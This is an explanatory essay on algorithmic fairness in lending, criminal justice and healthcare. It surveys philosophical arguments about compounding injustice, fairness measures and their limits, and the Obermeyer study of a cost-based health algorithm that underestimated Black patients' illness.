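The clearest case is a life insurer that charges Amy more because her partner abused her. Abused women are more likely to die during the term of a policy, so the higher price accurately reflects her risk, but it makes her pay for what her abuser did. Hellman extends this objection to Darnell, a Black man who earns less than he should because employers discriminated against him. When he applies for a mortgage, a lender tries to avoid relying on his salary by looking at his credit history, health and marital status instead. But discrimination may have affected all three. New data will help only if the developer deliberately looks for features that past injustice has affected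 less.

*Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) traces the idea to a 1969 case in which a federal court prohibited a company's seniority system that had effectively kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs.

A lender can follow the principle without knowing each applicant's history. Hellman thinks it should act on the best evidence it has, and that it has a stronger reason not to refuse someone when injustice is more likely to explain their file. If Black families would have had the same distribution of wealth as white families without the injustice, the lender would have refused 200 Black applicants instead of 400. So about half of the Black applicants it refuses are being harmed again by an earlier wrong, though the lender cannot tell which ones.

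Eidelson doubts that the link to an earlier wrong matters in the way Hellman thinks. He imagines a state that uses a personality test to decide which prisoners to release early. One prisoner fails because childhood abuse made him more prone to violence. Eidelson sees no special objection to keeping him in prison, because the state cares about his violence rather than its cause. It owes him what it owes any other prisoner who is equally badly off, equally dangerous and equally responsible for his situation.

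Eidelson grants that there may be something wrong with exploiting an injustice. An insurer that treats abuse as just another variable seems to accept the abuse. But family wealth would help a lender predict default even in a society with no history of discrimination, so a lender that uses it is not exploiting an injustice. Hellman's example of Aliyah, whose underfunded school left her without the skills employers want, is a partial reply. An employer chooses and weights its criteria knowing that schools are unequal, so it bears some responsibility for the result. This seems right, but it does not explain why Aliyah has a stronger claim than someone who lacks the same skills because of a childhood illness.

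Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?* that our intuitions about these cases are better explained by a different duty, the duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off, perhaps combined with a duty not to implicate ourselves in injustice. The two views differ if the lender refuses Darnell a loan because the house he wants has bad foundations. The refusal does not depend on any effect of discrimination, so it does not compound injustice in Hellman's sense, but it still adds to the burdens of someone who is unjustly badly off. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, Lippert-Rasmussen adds that people can compound injustice without showing disrespect, and that a separate duty of proportionality then fully explains what is wrong.

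Hellman replies to Eidelson that their intuitions may differ. She also leaves open whether there is a reason to avoid compounding misfortune. Her example is Brett, whose father and brother are in prison and whose chances of parole suffer because family criminality predicts reoffending. If the state should hesitate to hold this against Brett, the concern may be undeserved disadvantage in general. Amy's case supports a special concern with injustice much better than the lender's case does, because her insurer uses the abuse itself.

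### Inequality that follows race

Eidelson's own argument looks forward, and neither of its premises mentions a past wrong:

1. When advantages follow race, the pattern itself causes misery and injustice that an equally unequal society without the pattern would avoid.
2. Giving loans to the people most likely to repay tends to sustain that pattern or make it worse.
3. There is therefore a reason to lend differently, provided that doing so would weaken the pattern.

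Eidelson draws on work by economists, lawyers and philosophers to support the first premise. If race correlates with skills that are hard to observe, employers will use race to guess at them. Black workers who expect this have less reason to invest in those skills, which strengthens the correlation. Segregation makes this worse because people find jobs and learn skills through friends and neighbours, so one person's setback reduces the opportunities of others. Stigma also affects how society responds to a group's problems. Eidelson compares the harsh response to crack cocaine in Black communities with the more sympathetic response to opioid addiction in white ones.

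The second premise would hold even if the lender knew exactly who would repay. Half of the applicants are Black, but only 500 of the 1,250 who would repay (40%) are Black. Suppose the lender can fund 760 loans. If it knew who would repay and chose among them at random, about 304 of the loans would go to Black applicants. Using its scores, it instead lends to the 760 applicants with substantial assets, only 40 of whom are Black. Grant calls this problem evidentiary unfairness, and Eidelson expects it in other selection processes too.

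On this view, the reason to reduce the wealth gap would be just as strong if the gap had come about innocently. The argument therefore covers cases that Hellman's does not, such as a minimum height for prison guards that excludes most women. Women are not shorter because of any injustice, but the rule still helps to keep them out of jobs that men usually hold.

On this argument, the lender should approve more Black applicants because doing so benefits society, much as a city might vaccinate one neighbourhood first to stop an outbreak. The argument therefore gives a refused Black applicant no personal complaint. It is also a stronger case for a rule covering every lender than for a demand on one, since a single small bank hardly affects the racial pattern of wealth. This limitation matters less for Eidelson, who mainly uses the argument to justify anti-discrimination law.

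### Whether the present is a neutral starting point

Usually, only people who want to change an accurate model have to explain their choice. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) challenge this in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. They call a fairness measure "bias preserving" if a model that perfectly reproduced the recorded outcomes would always satisfy it, and "bias transforming" if such a model could violate it. Perfect predictions satisfy equalized odds but violate statistical parity when base rates differ, so equalized odds preserves the existing pattern and statistical parity may change it.

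One argument against acting on such data rests on the view that European non-discrimination law aims to change unequal conditions as well as to ensure equal treatment. If an algorithm can satisfy a fairness measure by reproducing the existing pattern perfectly, that measure takes current inequality as its baseline. Choosing it is therefore a substantive decision, and an institution that does so needs a justification just as much as one that tries to change the pattern.

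This classification puts the measures used by both sides of the COMPAS dispute in the same category. Perfect predictions are also calibrated, so both sides' measures preserve whatever inequality the recorded outcomes contain. The argument removes the presumption in favour of leaving things as they are, but it does not establish what the lender should do. Lenders have a serious justification for avoiding loans that people will not repay, and statistical parity has drawbacks, including the risk of levelling down.

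### Being judged by other people's records

Of the 400 Black applicants the lender refuses, 100 would have repaid. The lender refuses them because of how others with similar files behaved, and each could say, in Hinsch's words, "Don't judge me by my group!" This complaint does not depend on any history of injustice.

Taken literally, the complaint would rule out almost every decision made under uncertainty, since even a careful interviewer relies on what past applicants were like. Some writers therefore interpret it as a demand for more detailed information, so that the lender compares each applicant with a narrower group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eidelson has argued instead that decision-makers may use statistics about race or sex if they also pay attention to how each person's own choices distinguish them from the group. Family wealth is poor evidence of anyone's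 choices, so a lender that looks at nothing else fails its applicants in this respect. A record of paying rent on time is better evidence, although poverty affects that too.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer and Lippert-Rasmussen both argue that equality sometimes requires ignoring individual differences. For example, airports screen every passenger's bags, although some passengers are much more likely than others to carry something dangerous. Many people think this is fairer than searching only those who fit a profile.

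A lender could treat its applicants as individuals and still approve far fewer Black applicants than white ones. With perfect information, it would refuse only applicants who were going to default, 500 of them Black and 250 white. The complaint about generalisation is a reason to approve the 100 good borrowers the lender now refuses, but not a reason to approve someone who will default because discrimination left their family with no savings.

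Rima Basu and Sarah Moss discuss whether a belief can wrong someone even when it fits the evidence. In 1995, the Black historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at a private club the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman mistook him for staff and asked him to fetch her coat. Even if most Black people at the club worked there, her assumption seems to have wronged him. One explanation, known as moral encroachment, is that people need more evidence for a belief when holding it could wrong someone. This explanation applies less clearly to the lender, which can act on a 75% risk without assuming that any particular applicant will default.

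### Who should bear the cost

The lender did not cause the wealth gap, and closing it would be expensive. If a repaid loan earns one unit and a default loses one, the lender now makes 800 units. Approving the 400 Black applicants with few assets would reduce that by 200 units, because 100 would repay and 300 would default. Approving an applicant with a 52% risk of default would lose only 0.04 units on average. Hellman accepts that her principle may matter only in such marginal cases, and thinks it explains why employers and lenders should favour slightly less qualified applicants from historically disadvantaged groups.

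Competition can make even a modest duty difficult to fulfil. An insurer that stops charging abused women more could spread the cost among all its customers, but might then lose some of them to cheaper rivals. Hellman's solution is a law that binds every insurer. According to a 2015 article she cites, 42 American states had laws banning at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

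Hinsch gives another reason to focus on the whole market. A single biased employer may be unfair to a woman who can easily find work elsewhere, but if most employers reject her, she suffers the kind of harm that makes discrimination especially serious. Likewise, the lender's 400 refusals matter much more if every other bank uses the same information.

The lender also refuses 200 white applicants who have few assets and the same scores. If it approves only the Black applicants, the white applicants can complain that they would have received loans if they had been Black. Long's argument about procedure allows for this kind of complaint. Eidelson accepts that people outside the protected group may be just as badly off and just as deserving. In his view, the law can still treat them differently because helping them would not weaken the racial pattern.

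Lippert-Rasmussen's alternative duty would cover some of these white applicants, since people can be unjustly poor for reasons other than race. Hinsch would also consider how much a refusal hurts each person. For example, a bad credit rating based on frequent moves does more damage to someone with a low income and little education than to a well-paid professional.

Approving everyone with few assets, whatever their race, would cost the lender 300 units. But loans may not be the best way to use this money. Eidelson argues that someone concerned only with the worst off would often do better to give them the money directly, because the poorest people rarely come close to qualifying for the opportunities that anti-discrimination law protects.

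### Correcting the injustice somewhere else

Hedden raises a more general version of this point in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Suppose a city wants to reduce both traffic and inequality. Charging people to drive at rush hour reduces traffic but is harder on poor drivers. The city would do better to charge everyone and cut income tax for low earners than to exempt poor drivers. Similarly, society might address the wealth gap through taxes, reparations or criminal justice reform while letting lenders use accurate predictions.

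The lending example partly supports this. If wealth itself affects repayment, a grant that moves a family from few to moderate assets cuts its risk of default from 75% to 35%, while approving its loan under a more lenient threshold leaves the risk at 75%.

But the better policy may never be adopted. Hedden acknowledges that reparations are politically controversial and that a company selling a predictive model cannot change the tax system. He thinks there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon a fair algorithm, because fairness is not all that matters. His disagreement with Eidelson is therefore smaller than it first appears. Eidelson regrets the literature's emphasis on "fairness", because his objection to accurate predictions does not depend on their treating anyone unfairly.

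Hinsch separates the two issues even more sharply. He argues that a procedure treats people fairly if its predictions are equally reliable in every group, as the lender's refusals are. He denies that a procedure can be unfair to a group if it is fair to every member. But he thinks fair procedures can still produce unjust inequalities, and that correcting these inequalities requires redistribution. In his view, even a fair procedure must not impose disproportionate burdens on individuals or conflict with a just distribution across society.

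The objection that injustice should be corrected elsewhere is strongest against changing the prediction itself. Eidelson follows a 2018 argument by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that a decision-maker that cares about the make-up of the group it selects should keep the most accurate estimate and change how that estimate is used, for instance by setting different thresholds for different groups. A lender that did this would know how much risk it was accepting.

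The objection is weaker when a lender could make a difference now. Hellman's principle concerns what the lender itself does to victims of injustice, and the possibility of a better tax system does not change that. Access to credit also helps families build wealth, so lending decisions are part of the pattern a government would be trying to change.

### Loans that hurt the borrower

A loan can harm the borrower, though the arguments so far have mostly treated it as a benefit. Eidelson considers a bank that relaxes its criteria and gives mortgages to more Black applicants, many of whom then default and face foreclosure or bankruptcy. If these borrowers end up worse off than they would have been without a loan, the change may strengthen the racial pattern of disadvantage. His argument would then favour the original criteria, even though they produced a larger racial gap in approvals.

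Hellman's principle has a similar limit, since a lender compounds an injustice only if refusing the loan makes the victim worse off. When applicants have a 75% risk of default, lending to them does more harm than good on average if a default costs them more than a third of what they gain from a repaid loan. The principle then gives the lender little reason to approve the loans. Evidence is needed to establish how often more lenient lending has helped or hurt borrowers.

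The average combines applicants who would fare differently. Of every 100 Black applicants with few assets, 25 would repay the loan and benefit from it. If they lack savings because of discrimination, refusing them a loan adds to the harm that discrimination has done them, even though it protects the other 75.

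## The view that no statistic can show a system to be fair

Hellman and Eidelson object to the lender without relying on any of the standard measures. They are concerned with the history behind an applicant's file and the effect of a refusal on society, neither of which appears in a table of error rates. Other critics go further and argue that the search for the right measure was a mistake from the start.

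Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, trace the mistake to two assumptions that computer scientists make but rarely defend: that fairness has a short definition that fits every setting, and that any system meeting the definition is fair.

### What the impossibility theorems leave open

Green and Hu object to the common description of Kleinberg's and Chouldechova's theorems as proof that fairness is impossible. They argue that the theorems rule out only the perfect balance of a few particular statistics, and that calling this an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". They also think the description does harm, because it implies that ProPublica's criticism was correct but Northpointe did nothing wrong, and that one choice is as good as another. In their view, the theorems show that there are no easy answers but don't rule out right ones.

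The COMPAS dispute also drew attention away from questions that do not involve comparing black and white defendants. The tool misclassified about a third of each group, which may be too many regardless of any difference between the groups. Sentencing judges are supposed to consider deterrence, rehabilitation and just punishment as well as the risk of another crime, but they receive a score only for the risk. Green and Hu worry that judges will give risk more weight because it has been measured, which would change sentencing policy without any public debate.

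Green (2021) has since developed this criticism into "substantive algorithmic fairness", an approach that replaces formal models of fair decisions with an analysis of whether and how an algorithm can promote justice in practice.

### Measures borrowed from an ideal world

Political philosophers who do ideal theory describe a perfectly just society and judge the real one by how far it falls short. Those who do non-ideal theory start with a particular injustice, look for its causes and ask who should do something about it. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) argues that most work on fairness measures is ideal theory on a small scale. A developer supposes that some rate would be equal across groups in a fair world, measures the gap and adjusts the model until the gap closes.

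The size of a gap does not show its cause. American universities lack statistical parity between white and Black students, and also between white and East Asian students. Discrimination helped to produce the first gap, while the second favours East Asian students despite discrimination against them. A university that simply enforced parity would treat the two gaps as the same problem.

Closing a gap can also hurt some of the people it is meant to help. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment with admissions data from a computer science graduate programme. The model had to select men and women at equal rates without using their sex, so it favoured applicants in subfields that attract more women. The invented figures below show how this works when a department has 150 places and the model can adjust only the admission rate for each subfield.

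| Applicants | Number | Admitted at first | Admitted under parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in machine learning | 240 | 96 | 80 |
| Women in machine learning | 60 | 24 | 20 |
| Men in human-computer interaction | 60 | 12 | 20 |
| Women in human-computer interaction | 90 | 18 | 30 |

At first the department admits 36% of the men and 28% of the women. Under parity it admits a third of each, but women in machine learning, the subfield with the fewest women, lose four places. Women who apply in the future also have a new reason to avoid that subfield.

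A decision procedure can also treat groups equally while treating everyone badly. A judge who refuses parole to every prisoner without reading the files has the same refusal rate and the same error rates for every race. The prisoners can complain that the judge ignored their rights even if they don't know how anyone else fared.

Fazelpour and Lipton read the impossibility theorems as confirmation that the world is not ideal. A decision-maker controls only its own predictions, and an unjust society has already shaped the rest of the data, so no single institution can remove every disparity. They accept that measures are useful for finding disparities to investigate, but object to treating them as proof that a system is fair. The hiring company Pymetrics, for example, described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" on the basis of statistical parity alone. Defenders of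 a single threshold could agree with much of this, since they also oppose adjusting a model just to close a gap.

### Injustice without a culprit

Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, imagines Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology company's growth has pushed up rents. Her landlord evicts her so he can renovate and charge more, and other landlords are doing the same. She applies for a bank loan. The company's ethicists have made sure the loan algorithm satisfies a measure of equal opportunity, and Mandy receives the maximum amount. The company announces that it has put social justice into practice. But Mandy still cannot afford the city's rents, and she will probably fall into debt.

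Kasirzadeh draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of structural injustice. In her view, such injustice exists when social processes put large groups under threat of domination or deprivation while giving other people more opportunities. It usually results from many people and institutions pursuing their own aims within accepted rules, so there may be nobody to blame. Distributing loans differently leaves those processes in place.

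Young therefore separates responsibility from blame. Everyone who takes part in the processes has a responsibility to help change them, and that responsibility depends on their power, privileges, interest in change and ability to organise with others. On this view, the technology company should do something about housing as well as lending, and Mandy and her neighbours might organise to press the company to act.

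Hedden also thinks the best remedy for injustice often lies outside the model. But he concludes that the model itself may be perfectly fair, whereas Kasirzadeh concludes that its fairness may hardly matter. Kasirzadeh's conclusion is convincing in Mandy's case, because a loan is a poor remedy for high rent. It is less convincing when a bank turns down a shopkeeper with a sound business because of their race. Fair lending would help the shopkeeper even if housing in the city remained unjust. Kasirzadeh allows for this by treating structural and distributive justice as complements.

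### Whether sex and race can be separated from their effects

Many tests for discrimination change one trait and hold everything else fixed. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) quotes the US Supreme Court's description of such a test, which directs courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The paper adds that some of the impossibility theorems may not apply to fairness criteria based on causes.

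Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, doubt that one can change a person's sex while holding everything else about them fixed. They discuss a 1970s study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, which accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap arose because women more often applied to departments with many applicants for each place, and it disappeared within departments. To find the direct effect of sex, a causal analyst holds the choice of department fixed and asks whether the decision would have changed if the applicant's sex had been different.

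This method treats sex and choice of department as separate things, with the first causing the second. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that such patterns are part of what sex is as a social category. They compare it with being Catholic. Believing in the resurrection and attending Sunday Mass are part of being Catholic rather than effects of it, and Catholicism would be a different religion if nobody connected them with it.

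They contrast sex with having attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally and perhaps unkindly, but this would not resemble sex discrimination, because nobody's place in society depends on their earlobes. The rejections would start to resemble sex discrimination if teachers and parents steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics. So an analyst who removes these patterns also removes what makes sex discrimination a special kind of wrong.

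The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the argument to an algorithm that predicts who will succeed as a programmer. The algorithm has no information about applicants' sex, but it learns that people with mathematics degrees do well. If part of being male is being steered towards mathematics, then the degree is more than a proxy for sex, and the algorithm is using sex itself. A measure that compares men and women with the same degree would not detect this.

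The employer may still be acting fairly, since a mathematics degree can teach skills that programmers need. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that judging when it is wrong to use a person's sex in a decision requires a moral theory as well as an account of what sex is.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that a test can change a signal of race without changing race itself. For example, a researcher who sends employers identical applications under different names changes only what the employers see. Weinberger accepts that what counts as a signal of race depends partly on sociological and moral questions, and considers the approach compatible with the view that race is socially constructed.

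The reply defends experiments that change the name on a job application better than it defends fairness measures in general. If changing the name changes the decision, the employer has to explain why, whichever theory of sex or race is correct. But both applications list the same degree, so the experiment cannot show whether preferring mathematicians is fair. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* concludes that researchers can test for discrimination but have to state and defend a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment.

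### Explanation, contestation and a say in design

Another approach is to judge the procedure instead of its results. People might be entitled to an explanation of a decision, a chance to challenge it or a say in how the system works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an explanation could describe the training data, report an audit or list the factors that counted most in one person's case. It also cites the legal scholar Danielle Citron on why people should be able to challenge automated decisions and be heard.

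These rights would help an applicant whom the hypothetical lender refused because of a mistake in the records. They would do less for the 100 good borrowers in group A whose records are correct, because nobody can prove in advance that they will repay. A say in the system's design could help them more if it led the lender to consider rent payments.

In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues tried out a form of participation at Kiva, an American nonprofit whose website lets people lend small sums, most often $25, to borrowers in 79 countries. Kiva's algorithm recommends loans to lenders and does not score borrowers' risk, so a borrower may go without money because few lenders see the request.

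Nine employees from five departments took part in three workshops between December 2024 and June 2025, each with two one-hour sessions. The participants planned search results for a new lender and a personalised email for an existing one, chose the three factors that mattered most for fairness, and discussed who would gain or lose. The researchers sorted what they heard using organisational justice, a theory developed to study workplaces. It covers how respectfully people are treated and portrayed, how decisions are made, and how outcomes are distributed.

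Many of the employees' concerns would not appear in a comparison of funding rates. One suspected that lenders prefer borrowers with a large, clear photograph of a smiling face, which seemed unfair to other borrowers. Another suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the site, as farmers' markets do with stalls. A third worried that Kiva would be "playing God" if it told lenders which loans were most deserving. Personalised recommendations might stop lenders from discovering unfamiliar kinds of loans, but might also encourage them to return and fund more borrowers.

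Participants in each workshop agreed on three indicators. The most popular were lender conversion, which one participant linked to lenders coming back, and the funding rates of loans that were close to expiring or nearly funded. The employees found it much harder to combine the indicators into an overall verdict, because nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues plan to build a dashboard that shows a range of indicators for staff to discuss.

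The study is good evidence that people who run such a system care about more than the distribution of outcomes. It cannot show that consulting them makes lending fairer. No borrowers or lenders took part, so the employees had to speak for them. The study also ended by proposing more things to measure, including features of photographs and the share of lenders who rely on recommendations.

### Why the critics still need numbers

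Unequal treatment is hard to detect one case at a time. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues observe that a single unfunded loan reveals little, but repeated failures to fund borrowers from one group or region point to a wider problem. A harmless black defendant with a high COMPAS score could not have told from that score that such mistakes were more common among black defendants. ProPublica needed thousands of records to find this. Even Green and Hu's complaint that COMPAS makes too many mistakes about everyone depends on a statistic.

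Unfair procedures can be just as hard to detect. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another. The effects cancel out, so the model satisfies statistical parity even though it treats the groups differently. The proposed test calculates how much each feature contributed to each person's prediction, then trains a second model to predict each person's group from those contributions. If the second model does better than chance, the first is treating the groups differently. An explanation given to one applicant would not reveal this difference.

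### Measures as evidence

Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, would keep the measures but treat them as evidence about fairness rather than definitions of it. A violation is a reason to suspect unfairness, just as fingerprints on a weapon are a reason to suspect the person who left them. Further facts may outweigh the evidence or explain it away.

Fleisher gives examples of fair systems that fail a measure and unfair systems that pass one. Suppose a city wants to remove lead paint from houses, and Black-owned houses are more likely to have it. Lead can poison children and removing it is fairly cheap, so the city's system gives every house the highest score. Houses with that score are more likely to contain lead if they are Black-owned than if they are white-owned, which violates even weak calibration, but no homeowner has a complaint. By contrast, a college that chose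 white applicants carefully and Black applicants at random could satisfy statistical parity and still be unfair.

A rival view, contextualism, holds that each measure is a requirement of fairness in some settings but not in others. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari argue that equal error rates are necessary when a school gives money to students who might otherwise drop out. Fleisher replies that a school might direct more of the money to Black students to redress past wrongs. The error rates would then differ in the same setting, but the programme would still seem fair. Opponents of affirmative action will not accept this example, but the lead paint example does not depend on affirmative action.

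Fleisher's position would change the order of an audit. The auditor would begin with the moral reasons that matter in the setting and what is known about its causes, then work out what results a fair system would produce. Matching results would be some evidence that the system is fair, and a mismatch would be a reason to investigate. An auditor of the hypothetical lender would expect unequal false positive rates, since the base rates differ, and would not count them against the lender's scores. The auditor would be more suspicious if only 60% of the people refused in group A would have defaulted, because they all had a score of 0.75.

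Small groups need extra care because chance alone can produce a large gap. If a lender wrongly refuses 10% of good borrowers on average, a group with only 15 good borrowers will have a wrongful refusal rate of 20% or more nearly one time in five.

Fleisher thinks the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates is strong enough evidence of unfairness to outweigh the evidence from calibration, partly because the base rates would not differ in a just society. This is open to question, because the gap may reflect American society more than how the tool scores people. Fleisher would resist separating the two, since he thinks that whether a system is biased depends on the society around it.

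Before approving a new model with a smaller gap, the auditor would also check whether it had removed a cause of the unfairness, for example by using better records for the group the old model served badly. Fleisher warns against "news management", which means changing the evidence (here, the gap) without changing what it is evidence of (the unfairness).

This leaves auditors with a lot of discretion. A company could explain away almost any disparity after the fact, and auditors with different moral views will expect different results from a fair system. If auditors recorded their expectations before looking at the figures, after-the-fact explanations would be easier to spot, but auditors would still disagree about what results to expect.

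## Can data alone decide which measure is right?

Two auditors can agree on every figure in the hypothetical lender's records and still disagree about whether the lender is fair. A natural response, which might be called neutralism, is that estimating risk is a factual task and values enter only when someone acts on the estimate. Whether 35% of applicants with similar files default does not depend on anyone's politics, so a bank and a charity could use the same scores even if they disagreed completely about whom to lend to. Corbett-Davies and Goel's formula for the best threshold, c/b, separates the two tasks, with the model estimating the risk and the decision-maker supplying the costs and benefits.

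Neutralism seems to favour calibration, because calibrated scores match actual outcomes, whereas equalized odds and statistical parity usually require changing the scores because of their effects. If that is right, the data are enough to determine which measure a model should meet, and moral argument is needed only to choose the threshold.

### What training for accuracy produces

The best technical support for neutralism comes from Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*. Ordinary training looks for the scores with the lowest average error and ignores fairness. A loss function defines the error. Squared loss, for example, takes the difference between a person's score and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for a repayment) and squares it. Liu and colleagues compare a model's average loss with that of the best possible score, which uses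 every feature and also knows each person's group. For squared loss, they prove that

calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess loss)

where the excess loss is how far the model falls short of the best score. The calibration gap is the average distance between people's scores and the share who actually have the outcome, among people in the same group with the same score. If the excess loss is 0.0001, the gap is at most 4 percentage points. A nearly optimal model is therefore nearly calibrated, although nobody asked for calibration.

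The same training moves a model away from the other measures. Liu and colleagues define a separation gap, which is zero when people with the same outcome have the same average score in every group. For the best possible score, this gap is at least C × Q, where C is the share of the variation in outcomes that the features cannot explain and Q is the average distance between the groups' base rates and the overall base rate. The hypothetical lender has an overall base rate of 37.5%, and each group's base rate is 12.5 points away from it. If the three scores capture everything in the files, about 70% of the variation remains unexplained. The gap must then be at least 8.7 points, which is exactly what the lender's scores have, so only a less accurate model could have a smaller gap.

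Liu and colleagues tested this on records of 48,842 people, using 14 features to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. A standard statistical model was roughly calibrated by race and by gender, and leaving race or gender out of the features made it only slightly worse. As they added training examples, groups with the same score became closer in how often they earned more than $50,000, but the separation gap did not shrink.

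The result holds only if the model type is flexible enough, there are enough training examples, and the features roughly reveal each person's group. A tool that doesn't use sex or any features that reveal it can still overstate women's risk, as COMPAS did in Broward County.

The theorem shows that developers do not necessarily have to work to make a score calibrated, as is commonly assumed, but this does not make a calibrated score fair. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an appropriate standard only where we would expect ordinary training with enough data to be fair. A critic could use the theorem to argue that calibration is a low bar, since an institution can often meet it by doing what it would have done anyway. The theorem supports neutralism only if we also assume that what accurate training produces is purely factual, but what it produces depends on choices people make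 before training starts.

### A health model that predicted cost

The most important of these choices is often the target variable. In the 2010s, American hospitals and insurers used commercial algorithms to pick patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year.

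Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms. Companies usually keep such algorithms secret, but the researchers had this one's inputs and scores, as well as the patients' later records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, excluding race, to predict each patient's medical costs the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider the programme for those above the 55th.

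The scores were well calibrated as predictions of cost. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients, and they also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

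Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poverty, lack of transport, distrust of doctors and doctors' own attitudes can still keep people from getting care. An accurate prediction of cost would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

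Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target, and examined the highest-scoring 3% of patients under each model.

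| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The last column is a better guide than the simulation to what a developer could achieve, because the simulation uses patients' actual health, which no developer knows in advance. The three models have similar results in the other columns, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have had little reason to think the target mattered so much.

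The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to replace cost with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the same features and training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Neutralists can reply that this was a measurement error. The hospital wanted to know who was sick, the developer measured something else, and more data exposed the mismatch. This reply has considerable merit. A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, tested a tool for finding the least biased of several possible targets, using a sample of only 1,024 patients. But somebody had to choose the three candidates (the same three as in the table) and decide what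 would make one biased.

Predicting cost was defensible, since the programme was partly meant to save money and patients with high future costs might have benefited most from it. Predicting avoidable costs would also have been defensible. Claims records cannot determine whether such a programme should help the sickest patients, those who would improve most or those whose care is most expensive, because that depends on what the programme is for.

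The case also suggests that values need to be considered when the score is designed, before anyone acts on it. Doctors made the final decision for most patients, but their judgement corrected very little of the bias in the score. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That figure would have been 18.3% if the programme had picked patients at random from each level of the score, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each level.

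### Arrests as a record of crime

In criminal justice, models usually predict arrest, which reflects policing as well as crime. Suppose 1,000 defendants from each of two groups go free, and police arrest 240 from the first group and 120 from the second within two years. Perhaps 480 people in the first group and 240 in the second committed new offences, and police caught half of each. Or perhaps 400 people in each group did, and police caught 60% of the first group but only 30% of the second. A model calibrated to arrests would give the first group twice the average score of the second. This would be right in the first scenario but badly wrong in the second, where both groups reoffended at the same rate. The court's records would be identical in both scenarios, so an audit that used only those records could not distinguish them.

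This is still a factual question, and outside evidence such as surveys of crime victims can help answer it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mayson and others object to using arrest records in risk tools, and one alternative is to count only arrests for violent crime, which are thought to be less affected by policing. Counting only violent arrests does not always narrow the racial gap. In Broward County, the rate of rearrest for any offence was about 1.3 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, but for violent offences it was about 1.75 times as high.

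Even with perfect records of crime, courts would have to choose which outcome to predict. A judge who wants to prevent violence needs a different prediction from one who wants to prevent every offence, including minor drug possession. Both predictions may be accurate and still rank the same defendants differently.

### Features, groups and the loss function

When the target is flawed, the choice of features matters more. The number of police patrols in a defendant's neighbourhood might help to predict arrest but not crime. Adding it would make a model trained to predict arrest better at that task but worse at predicting crime, which is what the court cares about. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the health case to examine how the choice of features affects which patients a model selects.

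Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, observe that even a count of previous offences can reflect biased policing. They recommend modelling the causes behind the data, rather than deleting every suspect feature, so that the developer can estimate how large the bias is. But they point out that many causal models can fit the same dataset. Choosing between them takes experiments, expert knowledge and explicit assumptions about things nobody has measured.

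The choice of groups determines which disparities an audit can find. Obermeyer and colleagues compared all patients who identified as Black, including those who also reported other identities, with patients who identified only as white. They acknowledge that this kept them from studying combinations of racial and ethnic identities. The records would have allowed countless other groupings. Their choice was reasonable given the history they wanted to examine, but that is a moral and social reason.

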